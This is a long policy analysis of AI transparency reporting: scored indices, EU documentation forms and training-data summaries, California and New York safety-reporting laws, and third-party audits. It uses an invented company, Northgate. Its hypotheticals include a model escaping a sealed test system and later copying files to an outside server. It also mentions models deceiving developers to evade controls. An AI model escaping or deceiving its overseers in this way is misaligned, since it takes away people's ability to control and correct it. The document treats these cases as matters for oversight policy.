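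Willingness therefore seems to explain part of the gap. The second group scored 24% lower on these six indicators but 54% lower on the whole Index, so the form probably explains much of the rest. This is only a rough test, because some of the six indicators reflect business strategy more than openness. For example, a company that sells access to its model has a reason not to give it away.

A company can score fairly well without writing its own report. Anthropic didn't write one in 2025 and scored 46, more than Amazon, Google, Meta or OpenAI, which all wrote theirs. But Anthropic's staff had discussed the draft at length with the researchers who wrote it.

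The best evidence that scoring gets companies to disclose more comes from the stage when the researchers sent every company a draft report with scores and reasons, and invited it to respond. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The companies and indicators were the same before and after, so a change in either can't explain the increase.

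However, some of those points came from corrections rather than new facts, and a list of missing facts might have worked just as well without scores. Researchers could test this by sending every company such a list and telling a random half that their scores would stay private.

### Grading conduct as well as disclosure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how safely companies behave as well as what they publish. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The indicators have no fixed weights, so each expert decides what matters most. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+.

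The institute also sends companies a 35-question survey and publishes the answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai completed it in 2026. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in earlier editions.

The five companies that answered the survey also got the five highest scores. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, but the indicators have no fixed weights, so nobody can tell how much it helped. Z.ai scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud on a scale that goes up to 4.3. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the year it stopped answering, but the experts also criticised it over reports that people had used its chatbot to make sexual images of minors.

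The survey brought out some new information. When five companies took part in the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called it "a win for transparency". Sixteen of the 2026 questions are about whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed some details through the survey or in related documents. The institute also began asking whether outside testers have financial or other ties to the company, which is similar to the rewritten question 1f about who paid them.

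One drawback of grading conduct is that a company that admits a weakness gives the experts something to criticise. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing relates to its internal use of new models. It indicated that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute then recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand, and gave no other company that advice. Other companies may do the same or worse without having disclosed it.

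OpenAI's grade for risk assessment was among the highest despite the admission, but a company's lawyers could still reasonably conclude that saying nothing was safer. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish companies with poor practices from those that merely disclose little. The Transparency Index largely avoids this problem because a company can earn a point for an unflattering answer as long as it is specific.

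### Rating the safety frameworks

Some researchers rate the frameworks in which companies explain how they will manage the most serious risks. In one such rating, from December 2025, researchers scored 12 developers on 65 criteria each and gave a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. A company that wanted a better rating would therefore know what to change.

The AI Safety Index covers the same subject in four indicators, based on criteria from SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation. The indicators cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is in charge. Five of the nine companies had published a framework by mid-2026. Anthropic's framework got the highest grade, a B−, partly for its detailed definitions and thresholds.

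Companies have recently made their frameworks more complete, but the ratings may have had little to do with it, because American and European legal deadlines were approaching. According to the institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have also all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Low grades and public criticism evidently weren't enough to prevent this.

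Ratings of frameworks also depend on what companies write about their plans. A company can raise its score on many criteria by adding definitions and procedures while making the framework's central promise easier to get out of. As with model cards, readers need to see what each new version leaves out.

### The case against scoring

Companies learn to write what the scorers want. The Transparency Index first gave companies sample answers in 2025, and found that almost all of IBM's answers copied their format. IBM's list of risks, for example, begins with the same sentence as the sample. As with the Japanese guidance, copying does less harm when the sample contains specific facts. But some points require very little information. IBM earned one for a single sentence saying that it deals with safety risks during a particular stage of training.

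Refusals can become boilerplate too, though even a standard refusal is more informative than a blank. Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information was proprietary. Google declined to disclose information on 30, but sometimes gave reasons specific to the question, such as the danger that someone could tamper with its training data.

Weighting every indicator equally is a more serious problem. A company earns one point for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 companies did, and one point for publishing the results of its risk tests, which only four did. Writer scored 72 overall and OpenAI scored 35, but on the ten indicators about risks and the safeguards built into the model, OpenAI earned seven points and Writer earned four. A reader worried about dangerous models would get the wrong impression from the ranking.

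Experts who choose their own weights, as in the AI Safety Index, can count serious issues more heavily. But companies then can't predict which disclosures will improve their grade, and readers can't tell whether a new grade reflects a change in the company or in the experts' views. A simpler solution is to give risk its own score. The Transparency Index already publishes separate results for each subject, although it gives the overall ranking the most prominence.

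Companies can also refuse to take part. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report. In 2025, only seven of 23 (30%) agreed, and all seven had taken part before. One company that declined said its staff were too busy. Another said it wasn't an AI developer, and a third thought this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which took the top three places, all sell mainly to businesses.

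Microsoft was among those that declined, yet in the same year it wrote the longest of the Hiroshima reports, which nobody scores. The lack of a score may not be the only reason, since governments also back the Hiroshima framework. But participants in the Tokyo interviews about that framework objected when the researchers showed them a sample ranking. They had an interest in avoiding a ranking, but some of them might stop filing if the OECD introduced one.

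### What good performers gain

The main argument for scoring is that without it, companies get little reward for being frank. Suppose Northgate, the invented chatbot company, reports its three open faults, while a competitor writes only that it tests its products rigorously. Few customers will study both reports, and those who skim them may think Northgate has the worse product. If a scorer gives a point for disclosing the number of open faults, whatever the number is, Northgate scores higher.

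A high score benefits a company only if customers or investors pay attention to it. Wan and colleagues think businesses have more use for the disclosed information than consumers do, because a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy, so a score of 95 helps it sell them. But its customers may have wanted the information anyway, in which case the ranking benefited IBM but didn't cause it to disclose more.

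Other companies seem to have less to gain from a high score. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Some companies disclose little even at the risk of coming last, as xAI and Midjourney did when they tied for last place with 14 points each.

The Index also lets companies avoid a low rank altogether. The researchers compiled reports for six companies that hadn't submitted one, but left ten others unscored. A secretive company is therefore safer refusing to take part and hoping to be left out than giving poor answers. If the researchers scored every large developer, refusing would no longer protect anyone, and companies would have more reason to write their own reports. Scoring them all used to be impractical because each search took so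 much work. AI agents can now do much of the searching, although in 2025 experts still had to check whether the agent's findings were relevant.

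## How do legally required forms divide what is public from what is confidential?

Companies can decline to take part in a ranking, but they must obey reporting laws. These laws can also require facts that companies would never publish for competitors to read, because the facts can go to officials who must keep them secret. The European Union and California both use confidential reporting, but they keep different information from the public. Under the EU's rules, most technical facts about a model go to regulators and business customers, and the public gets a summary of the training data. In California, companies publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, while only the state receives reports on serious incidents and on the risks of models that companies use internally.

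### The EU form's three readers

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* has boxes beside each item for the AI Office, national regulators and downstream businesses, but none for the public. A cross in a box means that the item is for that reader.

A company should give downstream businesses the items meant for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office has to request its items, explain the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs at the time. National regulators have to make their requests through the AI Office. A company could therefore fill in the whole form without any official ever reading it, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

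Several facts appear on the form more than once, and some readers get a less precise version. The table shows what each reader could learn about a model built by Northgate, the fictional chatbot company.

| Item | AI Office | National regulators | Downstream businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 73 billion | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
| Size of training data | 14 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens | Nothing |
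| Length of training | 80 days, or 180,000 chip-days | 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Computing operations in training | 6.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | 4,200 megawatt-hours | 4,200 megawatt-hours | Nothing |
| Efforts to reduce bias in the data | About 200 words | About 200 words | Nothing |
| Hardware needed to run the model | Nothing | Nothing | About 100 words |

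Most of this division makes sense. A national regulator examining a recruitment tool built on Northgate's model doesn't need the exact number of parameters, and some downstream businesses may also be Northgate's competitors. But the ranges are so wide that a national regulator can't distinguish two models within the same power of ten, even if one took nine times as much computing power as the other. The top range for parameters is "more than 1 trillion", so a model just over that limit looks the same as one ten times larger.

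The row on bias is harder to defend. A hospital that uses Northgate's model to build a tool for sorting patients doesn't automatically learn how Northgate dealt with bias in its data, although that bias could affect the hospital's patients. The hospital can ask for more, but it has to know what to ask for. According to the code's transparency chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, a company must supply any further information that a downstream business needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, normally within 14 days.

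The suggested lengths for free-text answers are not minimums, so a company could write two vague sentences where the drafters suggested 400 words. The items on bias and unsuitable data cover a company's methods "if any", a qualifier that also appears in the 2025 Hiroshima questions. Vague answers are less of a problem here because the AI Office can demand additional information, which a reader of a Hiroshima report can't.

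Signatories must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after they release a model. A regulator can therefore see what a company recorded at the time, even if the company has since rewritten its website.

The form has no field for tests of dangerous abilities, because those results belong in the separate Safety and Security Model Report.

### The summary anyone can read

The EU's template for summarising training content is different because companies' answers are made public. The European Commission, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), calls it a "common minimal baseline". The law firm Slaughter and May explains that companies must post the summary on their own website and wherever they publicly distribute the model, no later than the model's release in the EU. They can give less detail about some kinds of data, such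 as licensed data.

The duty began in August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce it until 2 August 2026, and companies have until 2027 for some older models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, after what it called an exhaustive search. Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a Dublin research group that tracks the summaries, counted 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its live tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80.

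The timing suggests that companies responded to the prospect of fines more than to the duty itself. Some of the increase must also come from newly released models and from better searching, since AIAL found many summaries only after following several links. OpenAI, for example, had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with the model's documentation.

AIAL grades each summary for transparency, which includes completeness and clarity, and for usefulness, which depends on whether people can find it, understand it and act on it. The grades below cover all of each developer's summaries that AIAL has graded so far.

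| Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | D to C+ | F to C |

Of the 64 summaries with grades, 27 got a D+ or lower for usefulness. All the companies had the same template, so it can't be the reason one summary got an A+ and another an F. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative build their models from openly available data, so describing it carries little risk for them. The largest developers face lawsuits over their data, and a precise answer could help the people suing them.

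The template makes omissions easy to identify. It has a place to list the websites visited by a company's crawler, the software that collects web pages. In August, AIAL found that no company had named them. Most companies wrote that they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't specify which edition, so a newspaper couldn't check whether its articles were included. Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawler, and website owners need that name to block it.

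Companies also used vague wording to fill in fields that called for facts. AIAL cites Microsoft, which wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content. A reader can't tell whether Microsoft used the method on that model. AIAL concluded that most companies were trying to "box-tick" their way out of their obligations.

The unit of reporting was again a problem, because companies grouped models differently. Google covered whole families of models with a single summary, even where it had trained the models differently. Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often showed important differences. OpenAI published a summary for one version of GPT-5.6, called Luna, but AIAL couldn't find one for another version, Sol. OpenAI may not need a second summary if Sol is only a modified Luna, but outsiders don't know whether it is.

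AIAL lists 46 models that it believes lack a legally required summary. The list is preliminary, and some of those summaries may exist where nobody has looked. It includes four models from IBM and two from Writer, and the tracker shows no summary from either company. Yet IBM and Writer came first and second in the 2025 Transparency Index. If AIAL is right, a company can do very well on a voluntary scored form and still fail to publish a legally required one, perhaps because different departments handle them or because only the Index brings it good publicity.

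Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Recommendations*, advise companies to follow the template as exactly as possible and to mention the summary on the model's own web pages. The Commission could more reliably help readers find the summaries by listing them all on one public page, as the OECD does for the Hiroshima reports. Readers could then notice a missing summary as easily as an empty field.

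### What California requires companies to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls in its findings for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by AI developers. The law has made reporting mandatory since January 2026 but does little to standardise it, because it sets no layout, length or level of detail.

The company-wide safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside testers, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company that weakens a promise to pause development would therefore have to explain why, if the change counts as material.

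The report for each new model has a basic part that applies to every developer the law covers. It consists of the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of this deals with danger directly. Large developers must add summaries of four more things:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
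- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps they took to follow their framework.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading human control. Companies don't have to report on smaller or slower harms, such as discrimination or bad medical advice.

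The word "summaries" gives companies a lot of freedom. No rule requires them to name a test, give a score or state how many questions a model answered. A company could describe outside evaluation by writing that two organisations took part, without naming them or reporting their findings. The STREAM checklist for system cards is far more demanding.

John Bailey defends this flexibility in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. He argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a strong objection to a detailed list of required tests, which would soon be out of date, but, as with STREAM, a weaker one to basic fields such as the test date, model version and number of attempts.

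### Redaction

A California developer may remove information from a published document if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer must keep the complete version for five years.

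This is close to the "withheld" box proposed earlier for the Hiroshima form, except that the company doesn't have to say when it will publish the information or review the decision.

The rule also has a large gap, because it applies when a company removes something from a document, and a summary can leave the same thing out from the start. Northgate has to explain itself if it blacks out a test score in a report, but it seems to have nothing to explain if it writes a summary that never included the score. A form with a labelled field for the score would close the gap, because Northgate would have to fill in the field or justify leaving it empty.

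### What only the state sees

Large developers normally send their summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, but a company can set another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

All developers covered by the law must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law comes closest to a fixed form in its requirements for the office's reporting system, which must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use.

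California's public records law doesn't apply to the incident reports or the internal-use summaries. Legislators reasoned that such documents could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed. There is no such report for the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn even how many there were.

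Anonymised totals may not be very informative either. The law covers only the few companies that are large enough, and serious incidents should be rare. If there is only one incident in a year, any useful description of it might identify the company, so the office may be able to publish little more than the count.

### New York and the next changes

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules. If that power covers the format of reports, the office could create a fixed form for some of them without new legislation.

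California and New York have the same requirements for model reports and the same rules on redaction, but their wording on frameworks differs slightly. A California developer must describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, whereas the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the requirements for both frameworks and model reports as identical, but a general statement of principles is a weaker answer to the New York version. How much weaker depends on how the state interprets "in detail", which the section doesn't define.

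New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also exempts the reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers can already register with the new office and must do so by 1 January. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

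California's law may soon change. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for state-set safety standards, independent testing and wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Five days later, he asked legislators to pass them within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, 2026). They are still proposals.

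Congress could also override parts of the state laws. A bipartisan draft House bill would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

### Following one test result

Suppose Northgate trains a much larger model, which all these rules cover. Its staff start using the model for programming on 1 March. On 1 April, testers give it 50 chances to break out of a sealed computer system, and it succeeds nine times, or 18%. Engineers add a monitoring program, and in a second test the model gets out twice, or 4%. Northgate releases the model on 1 September.

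| Reader | What the reader gets | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of the risk from internal use, perhaps without the figures | By about 1 July, or on Northgate's own schedule |
| EU AI Office | A full account in the Safety and Security Model Report | Normally by release |
| EU national regulators | Nothing from the documentation form, which has no field for it | Not applicable |
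| Downstream businesses in the EU | Nothing automatically, but more information if they need it and ask | Normally within 14 days of asking |
| Public | A summary of the assessment and its results | 1 September |

The EU row assumes that Northgate has signed the code of practice. Signatories publish a shortened version of the Safety and Security Model Report only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so Europeans may learn more about the test from a Californian document than from a European one.

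A short version of Northgate's public summary might read: "We tested whether the model could evade our control. With our safeguards in place, the risk was below our threshold. An outside firm took part." A longer version would give both success rates, the number of attempts, the threshold and the name of the firm. Both seem to cover the subjects on California's list, as long as the short one isn't misleading. But only the longer version shows that the model's safety depends on a monitoring program, which anyone running the model in a different setting would want to know.

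The public also learns about the risk five months after the test, and Northgate's staff were using the model that whole time. If the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, internal use can be as risky as release, and many of the people who might be harmed never use the product.

Suppose that in June the model breaks out of a real system at Northgate, copies some files to an outside server and hurts nobody. Under California's definition, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident without injuries can still qualify if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and thereby showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Northgate might conclude that its case doesn't meet that test and report nothing. Such a case is plausible. As one reason for the new proposals, the Governor of California cites dozens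 of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

### The case for confidential reports

The EU form shows that confidential reporting can reveal much more than public reporting. It entitles the AI Office to know the exact computing power and energy used to train a model, which several developers now refuse to tell the Transparency Index. Environmental reporting offers some support for this, since some companies answer CDP's questionnaire but don't make their answers public.

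Companies may also write franker early warnings if the warnings are private. Northgate's engineers may not know in June why their model escaped. If every preliminary report became public, the company's lawyers would want to wait for certainty and remove anything that looked like an admission, and the state would have less time to respond.

But these arguments show only that confidential forms can get better answers, and nobody outside the authorities can check whether they do. AIAL was able to grade 64 training summaries, and outside researchers noticed that Google's biology results lacked a comparison with human experts, because those documents were public. Outsiders can't examine a completed *Model Documentation Form* or an internal-use summary in the same way. If most of them contain boilerplate, only officials can object, and they may have little time and few specialists.

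Secrecy can also keep regulators from learning from one another. California's office can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law doesn't mention officials in other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. An official in New York could then notice that a company had described the same risk differently in California.

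Designers can reduce the conflict by deciding field by field who sees what, as the EU form does, and adding a fourth column for the public. Under the form, a potentially large group of downstream businesses already receives details such as a model's intended uses, size range and types of training data. Publishing much of this information would reveal little more to competitors. For sensitive items, the public column could state only that the company ran a test, when it did so and which authority has the result. Readers couldn't judge the result, but they would know which authority to ask about it.

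### Does the legal minimum become the maximum?

A company that used to publish a detailed system card could see that California's list requires only a few summaries and cut the rest. The California Legislature seems to have anticipated this, and included a sentence that encourages companies to match or exceed the industry's best practices but doesn't require it. New York's version omits that sentence, which may not matter much because it had no legal force.

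The European Commission meant its template for training data summaries to be a minimum, and most large developers have yet to meet it. Most of them had disclosed little about their training data before, so the summaries weren't replacing fuller accounts. The law has produced more documents than there would otherwise have been, though many contain little detail. Sustainability reports also grew longer, but with more boilerplate, after disclosure became compulsory.

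The danger that companies may publish less once they can report confidentially is greater for subjects on which they already publish more than the law requires, such as tests for dangerous abilities. AI21 Labs is a possible example on another subject. It stopped publishing its computing power and energy use in 2025, the year EU rules gave regulators a way to get those figures confidentially, but there is no evidence that the rules were the reason.

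No published study seems to have compared system cards from before and after California's law took effect. Researchers could grade cards from 2025 and 2026 with the same checklist. The law covers only models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so they could also compare changes in those models' cards with changes in the same companies' cards for smaller models. If the larger models' cards became shorter or vaguer by comparison, the law's list of required disclosures would be a likely cause. The EU's rules would complicate this comparison because they also apply to many smaller models. Companies also tend to write less about smaller models, which would complicate it further.

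New York's law will allow a simpler check. Large developers will probably publish one framework for both states, so the law's stricter wording should affect every framework from January 2027. Researchers could compare each company's last framework of 2026 with its first of 2027 and count the named thresholds, tests and decision-makers under each of the ten subjects.

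## What changes when someone checks the answers?

A law can force a company to answer a question, but the answer may still be false. Whether anyone finds out depends on who checks the answer and whether it is specific enough to check. No AI template requires assurance, which is an independent check of what a company reports. Evidence from other fields suggests that assurance can make reports more accurate, but also that auditors who depend on a company for their fee may approve badly wrong figures.

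### From a signature to an audit

The weakest arrangement is no check at all. A signed statement that the answers are accurate and a check that the company hasn't skipped a question are both slightly stronger. Legal liability for false statements gives a company more reason to be careful, and a regulator that can demand evidence can find out whether the company was careful. Assurance is the strongest check because an independent party examines the evidence routinely, before anyone has a reason to suspect the company.

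The Hiroshima framework is near the bottom of this scale. The 2025 form ended with a box where the company confirmed that its answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge. The Word copy of version 2.0 has no such box, but the OECD still requires companies to attest to their answers, so the box may appear when they file online. The new form does not require a company to say whether anyone has audited its answers. It mentions independent auditors only in two lists of groups that a company might exchange reports or work with.

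The OECD can ask a company for supporting information that isn't public. It can also remove the company from its public list if the company gave information it knew was inaccurate, or if it acted inconsistently with its report. But OECD staff don't assess the substance of the answers, so they would probably learn that an answer was false only from a journalist, a rival or an employee.

| Template | Strongest check on the answers | What a company risks by answering falsely |
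|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | None, unless it serves as an SB 53 report | Public criticism |
| Transparency Index | Researchers judge whether each answer discloses enough | Public criticism, and perhaps a lost point |
| Hiroshima framework | Signed statement and completeness check | Removal from the OECD's list |
| SB 53 reports | Liability for false or misleading statements | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
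| EU documentation form and training summary | AI Office can demand evidence | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A law can also strengthen a voluntary form. SB 53's ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk from its most powerful models, wherever it says it. If a large developer lied in its Hiroshima report about testing for biological weapons, the OECD could only remove it from a list, but California could apparently sue.

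### Making "we conduct red teaming" checkable

Northgate, the invented chatbot company, could write "we conduct red teaming" on the 2025 Hiroshima form or tick a box for it on version 2.0. An auditor could confirm either claim by finding one test in the company's files, however small. Here is a version that an auditor could properly confirm or refute:

*From 2 to 13 March 2026, five testers from Harrow Security spent ten working days attacking version 2.1 of our chatbot, with all its safeguards on. They tried to obtain instructions for weapons, malware and fraud. They found 14 ways around the safeguards. We closed 11 before releasing the chatbot on 7 April and left three open. We have kept the contract, the testers' report and the logs of their conversations.*

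| Part of the claim | What an auditor would examine | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version numbers in the logs and in the released product | The testers had an older version |
| Dates | Times in the logs, and Harrow's invoices | Testing took three days |
| Testers | The contract, and confirmation from Harrow | Two of the five worked for Northgate |
| Scope | Northgate's instructions to the testers | Northgate told them to skip malware |
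| Findings | The testers' report, and fresh attempts to use the 11 closed faults | A "closed" fault still works |
| Records | The files themselves | The logs are missing |

The auditor can confirm that the 14 faults exist by looking up each one in Northgate's files, but this won't reveal any that Northgate left out. To find those, the auditor also has to start with the testers' report, preferably a copy straight from Harrow, and check that every fault in it appears in Northgate's answer. A form that requires companies to name their testers makes this possible.

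An auditor can still check only what the form covers. Even if every figure in Northgate's answer were correct, readers would not learn about the email feature it held back. An auditor also cannot say whether the testing was "rigorous" unless the form or a standard defines the word.

### Two levels of assurance, often for a few figures

Companies can buy one of two levels of assurance on a sustainability report. For reasonable assurance, the level given on annual accounts, auditors gather enough evidence to state that the figures are free of material errors, meaning errors large enough to affect a reader's decision. For limited assurance, auditors do much less, mainly questioning staff and looking for figures that seem unusual, and they state only that they found nothing to suggest a material error.

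The lighter check can easily miss a problem. Suppose two of the 11 faults that Northgate reported as closed are still open, and the auditor retries only four of the 11, chosen at random. The chance that all four come from the nine that Northgate really closed is:

9/11 × 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 0.38

The auditor would miss both open faults 38% of the time. Retrying all 11 would find them but cost more. Real limited assurance may involve even less direct testing.

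Most sustainability assurance is limited assurance. In its *State of Play* surveys of large companies worldwide, the International Federation of Accountants found that the share of reporting companies with some assurance rose from 51% in 2019 to 64% in 2021, mostly at the limited level. The EU planned to move its mandatory sustainability reports from limited to reasonable assurance, but its lawmakers agreed in 2025 to drop that step.

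"Some assurance" may also cover only a few figures. Google's 2024 environmental report had limited assurance only for certain figures on emissions, energy and water. The US climate disclosure rule that the SEC adopted in 2024, which never took effect, would have required assurance only for greenhouse gas emissions, and only from larger companies.

Starting with emissions makes sense because auditors have agreed methods for checking them. But if a company can choose which figures to have checked, it can leave out the doubtful ones, and readers who see an auditor's name may assume the auditor checked everything. An AI company could have an auditor check its energy use and the number of its outside testers, but not the faults those testers found.

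### What happens to the reports

*Corporate Social Responsibility Assurance and Reporting Quality* (Ballou, Chen, Grenier and Heitger, 2018) studied restatements, in which a company corrects or recalculates figures from an earlier report. Companies that bought assurance were more likely to restate, most likely because auditors found old mistakes or prompted them to improve their definitions and methods. Companies have little reason to correct figures that nobody examines, so a higher rate of restatement is not necessarily a sign of worse reporting.

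Companies choose whether to buy assurance, though, and those that do may already be more careful. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much stronger evidence, although it tested how auditors were chosen and paid, not whether to have an audit. Certain industrial plants there must have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

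Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 plants. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air. The researchers' own measurements put the share at 59%.

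For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers made all the changes at once. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI model. But the auditors in the normal system were formally independent, and their reports still left out most of the violations. The White House's current plan for AI audits has the same weakness, because companies hire the auditors.

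There is less evidence on whether assurance changes a company's wording, and the closest comes from financial accounts. Since 2019, auditors of large American companies have had to describe publicly the matters they found hardest to audit. In *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters* (2023), Jenna Burke and three colleagues found that companies then revised their own notes on those matters. Companies apparently write more carefully about a subject when they expect the auditor to write about it too. If an AI company's auditor published only a one-line opinion, it probably wouldn't have that effect.

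### AI audits at the end of 2026

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each hire "an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. By then, each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce how it will introduce technical controls. The quoted wording comes from a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

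The commitments implement an accord that the companies signed in September, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as part of a self-regulatory approach. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

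The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls, so some may hire an auditor a month before they have settled what to audit. Each company will write its own standards, so two could both pass an audit while meeting very different requirements, and readers couldn't compare the results.

"Monitoring model safety" also differs from providing assurance on a report. An auditor could advise a company privately for a year and never publish an opinion on whether its system card is accurate. The announced commitments don't include publishing the auditors' findings.

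In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) use "assurance" more broadly than accountants usually do. They mean an examination of both a system's results and the process that produced them, with advice on how to improve. Their prototype for doing this has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each group involved, a scale for grading the system against good practice, and a template for the final report.

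The researchers tested it on a private firm's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. The results were encouraging, but they acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Neither system resembles the most powerful general-purpose models. An auditor can ask whether a housing tool allocates housing fairly because that is its only purpose, but nobody can list everything people will do with a chatbot.

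The same paper describes a trade-off between access and independence. A company's own staff can see all its data but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders may be unable to get the information they need. An auditor checking Northgate's claim would need its contracts, logs and old versions of the model, as well as permission to attack the current one. There is also no mature system for training and accrediting AI auditors, so a company can call almost anyone it hires an auditor.

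Independent auditors will be hard to find when few people have the skills. An evaluation group that tests a model before release can't credibly audit the company's account of that test, because it would be checking its own work. The Gujarat experiment suggests one remedy, in which companies could pay into a shared fund and a government or another neutral body would choose the auditors and pay them from it. A second group could then repeat a random selection of the auditors' checks.

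A simpler option would be for the OECD to add a question about independent checks to version 2.0. Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies state whether anyone has independently audited parts of their Hiroshima reports, who did so, when, and what they found. The question could read: *Which of your answers, by number, has an independent party checked? For each, name the party and who paid it, state whether the assurance was limited or reasonable, and give the date and the findings. If none, write "none".* Identifying the checked answers by number would prevent a company from using assurance on one figure to make the whole report look reliable.

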